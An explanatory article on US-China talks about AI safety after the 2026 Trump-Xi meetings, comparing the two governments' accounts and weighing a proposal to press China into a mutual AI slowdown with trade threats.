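The US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI safety even though neither wanted a slowdown. As a first step, Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again on 19 November, during a gathering of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI.

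The table compares American officials' accounts with the official Chinese one, which the state news agency Xinhua published as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

| Subject | American accounts | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Trump announced "joint guardrails" | Xi wanted closer communication and coordination on security risks |
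| Human control | Bessent said humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |
| Competition and cooperation | Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead | Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" |

The accounts are compatible, but the Chinese one commits Xi to much less. It does not mention joint guardrails, military decisions or slower development. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, was similarly unimpressed by what Trump achieved.

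Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He may have wanted an arrangement with China alone or meant little by "guardrails".

The military understanding had a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Bessent described a wider rule, which would cover all major military operations. He told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders may have been able to agree on it because neither country would have to stop improving its models or give up a chance to overtake the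 other. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 made a similarly easy choice when they unanimously called for limits on military spending without setting any.

### A deal that does not leave China second

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib published a plan in October for getting China to accept a real AI slowdown. They argue that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so they want a mutual deal and think the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get it.

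The threat is meant to make refusing less attractive. Suppose China values continuing the race at 10 points, a mutual slowdown at 8, and a slowdown that keeps it second at 4. The table shows what happens if the United States threatens trade restrictions that would take 3 points off the value of refusing.

| China's choice | Value without a threat | Value with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 10 | 7 |
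| Accept a mutual slowdown | 8 | 8 |
| Accept permanent second place | 4 | 4 |

Without the threat, China would keep racing. With it, China would prefer the mutual slowdown, but it would still race rather than accept second place. To get China to accept second place, the United States would need a threat worth more than 6 points. In this example, a smaller threat can work if the terms are fairer.

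China also has to believe the threat. If it sees only an even chance that Washington would carry it out, the expected loss falls to 1.5 points. Racing is then worth 8.5, so China would refuse.

China has some reason to doubt American resolve, because restricting trade would hurt the United States too. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that breaking off economic ties would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in lost sales over ten years. Restricting trade would presumably cost less than ending it, but China could retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China depends less on the American market than it once did and has already withheld critical minerals and magnets from the United States.

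American policy on chips was also unsettled. In November Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the restrictions. In December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicted that Washington would end up somewhere in between. Washington's threats were hard to believe while it had not decided how much it wanted to bargain.

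### How threats can confirm the suspicion

Chinese commentators already thought American talk of safety was a cover for containing China. A threat to cut trade unless China slowed its AI would look to them like proof. It could also worsen reactive devaluation, since Chinese officials might dislike even fair terms that came with an ultimatum.

China has grounds to be suspicious of the AI proposals because an earlier argument for controlling AI led to chip restrictions aimed mainly at China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware it needs. American supporters of this idea gradually came to see China as the most important target.

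Pressure can also weaken later threats. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that American export controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. As China buys less, the United States has less to withhold. If the threat in the example reduced China's payoff by only 1 point instead of 3, racing would be worth 9 and China would again refuse the mutual slowdown.

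For a threat to work, the United States must also be willing to hold back if China agrees. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Washington had offered no slowdown for China to refuse. If restrictions keep coming whatever China does, China has little to gain by agreeing to one. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

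Some Chinese officials may distrust arms agreements with the United States altogether. Mark Beall recalled in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that he had told a counterpart in Beijing about the years of work behind American and Soviet nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but the concern is reasonable for a country that expects to be the weaker partner.

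Pressure helped produce an agreement in 1922, when Japan accepted a smaller fleet rather than face a race it could not win. But Japan also got a promise about Pacific bases in return, and it still left the treaty system.

A comparable concession to China might be a clause that lets it catch up. China would need enough chips to reach the American level, so the United States would probably have to relax its export controls, which Amodei and Bessent both want to keep. Goldstein and Salib's condition is therefore hard to meet even if China takes the threat seriously.

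Others would start smaller. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argued before the September summit that pacing requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. It thought the two governments needed to signal that they took the subject seriously, or important groups might ignore it.

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, suggested in October that the two countries start by monitoring and responding to AI incidents together. In an interview published in Chinese, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (Zhang [张], 2026), he said that the world had to slow the race, but that no country would want to slow down if a major competitor stayed outside the agreement. Chinese readers could therefore find a foreign advocate's case for slowing down in their own media. Sharing information about incidents would not require either government to accept falling behind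 the other. It would not slow the race by itself, but it could give both governments better evidence of whether they needed to slow down.
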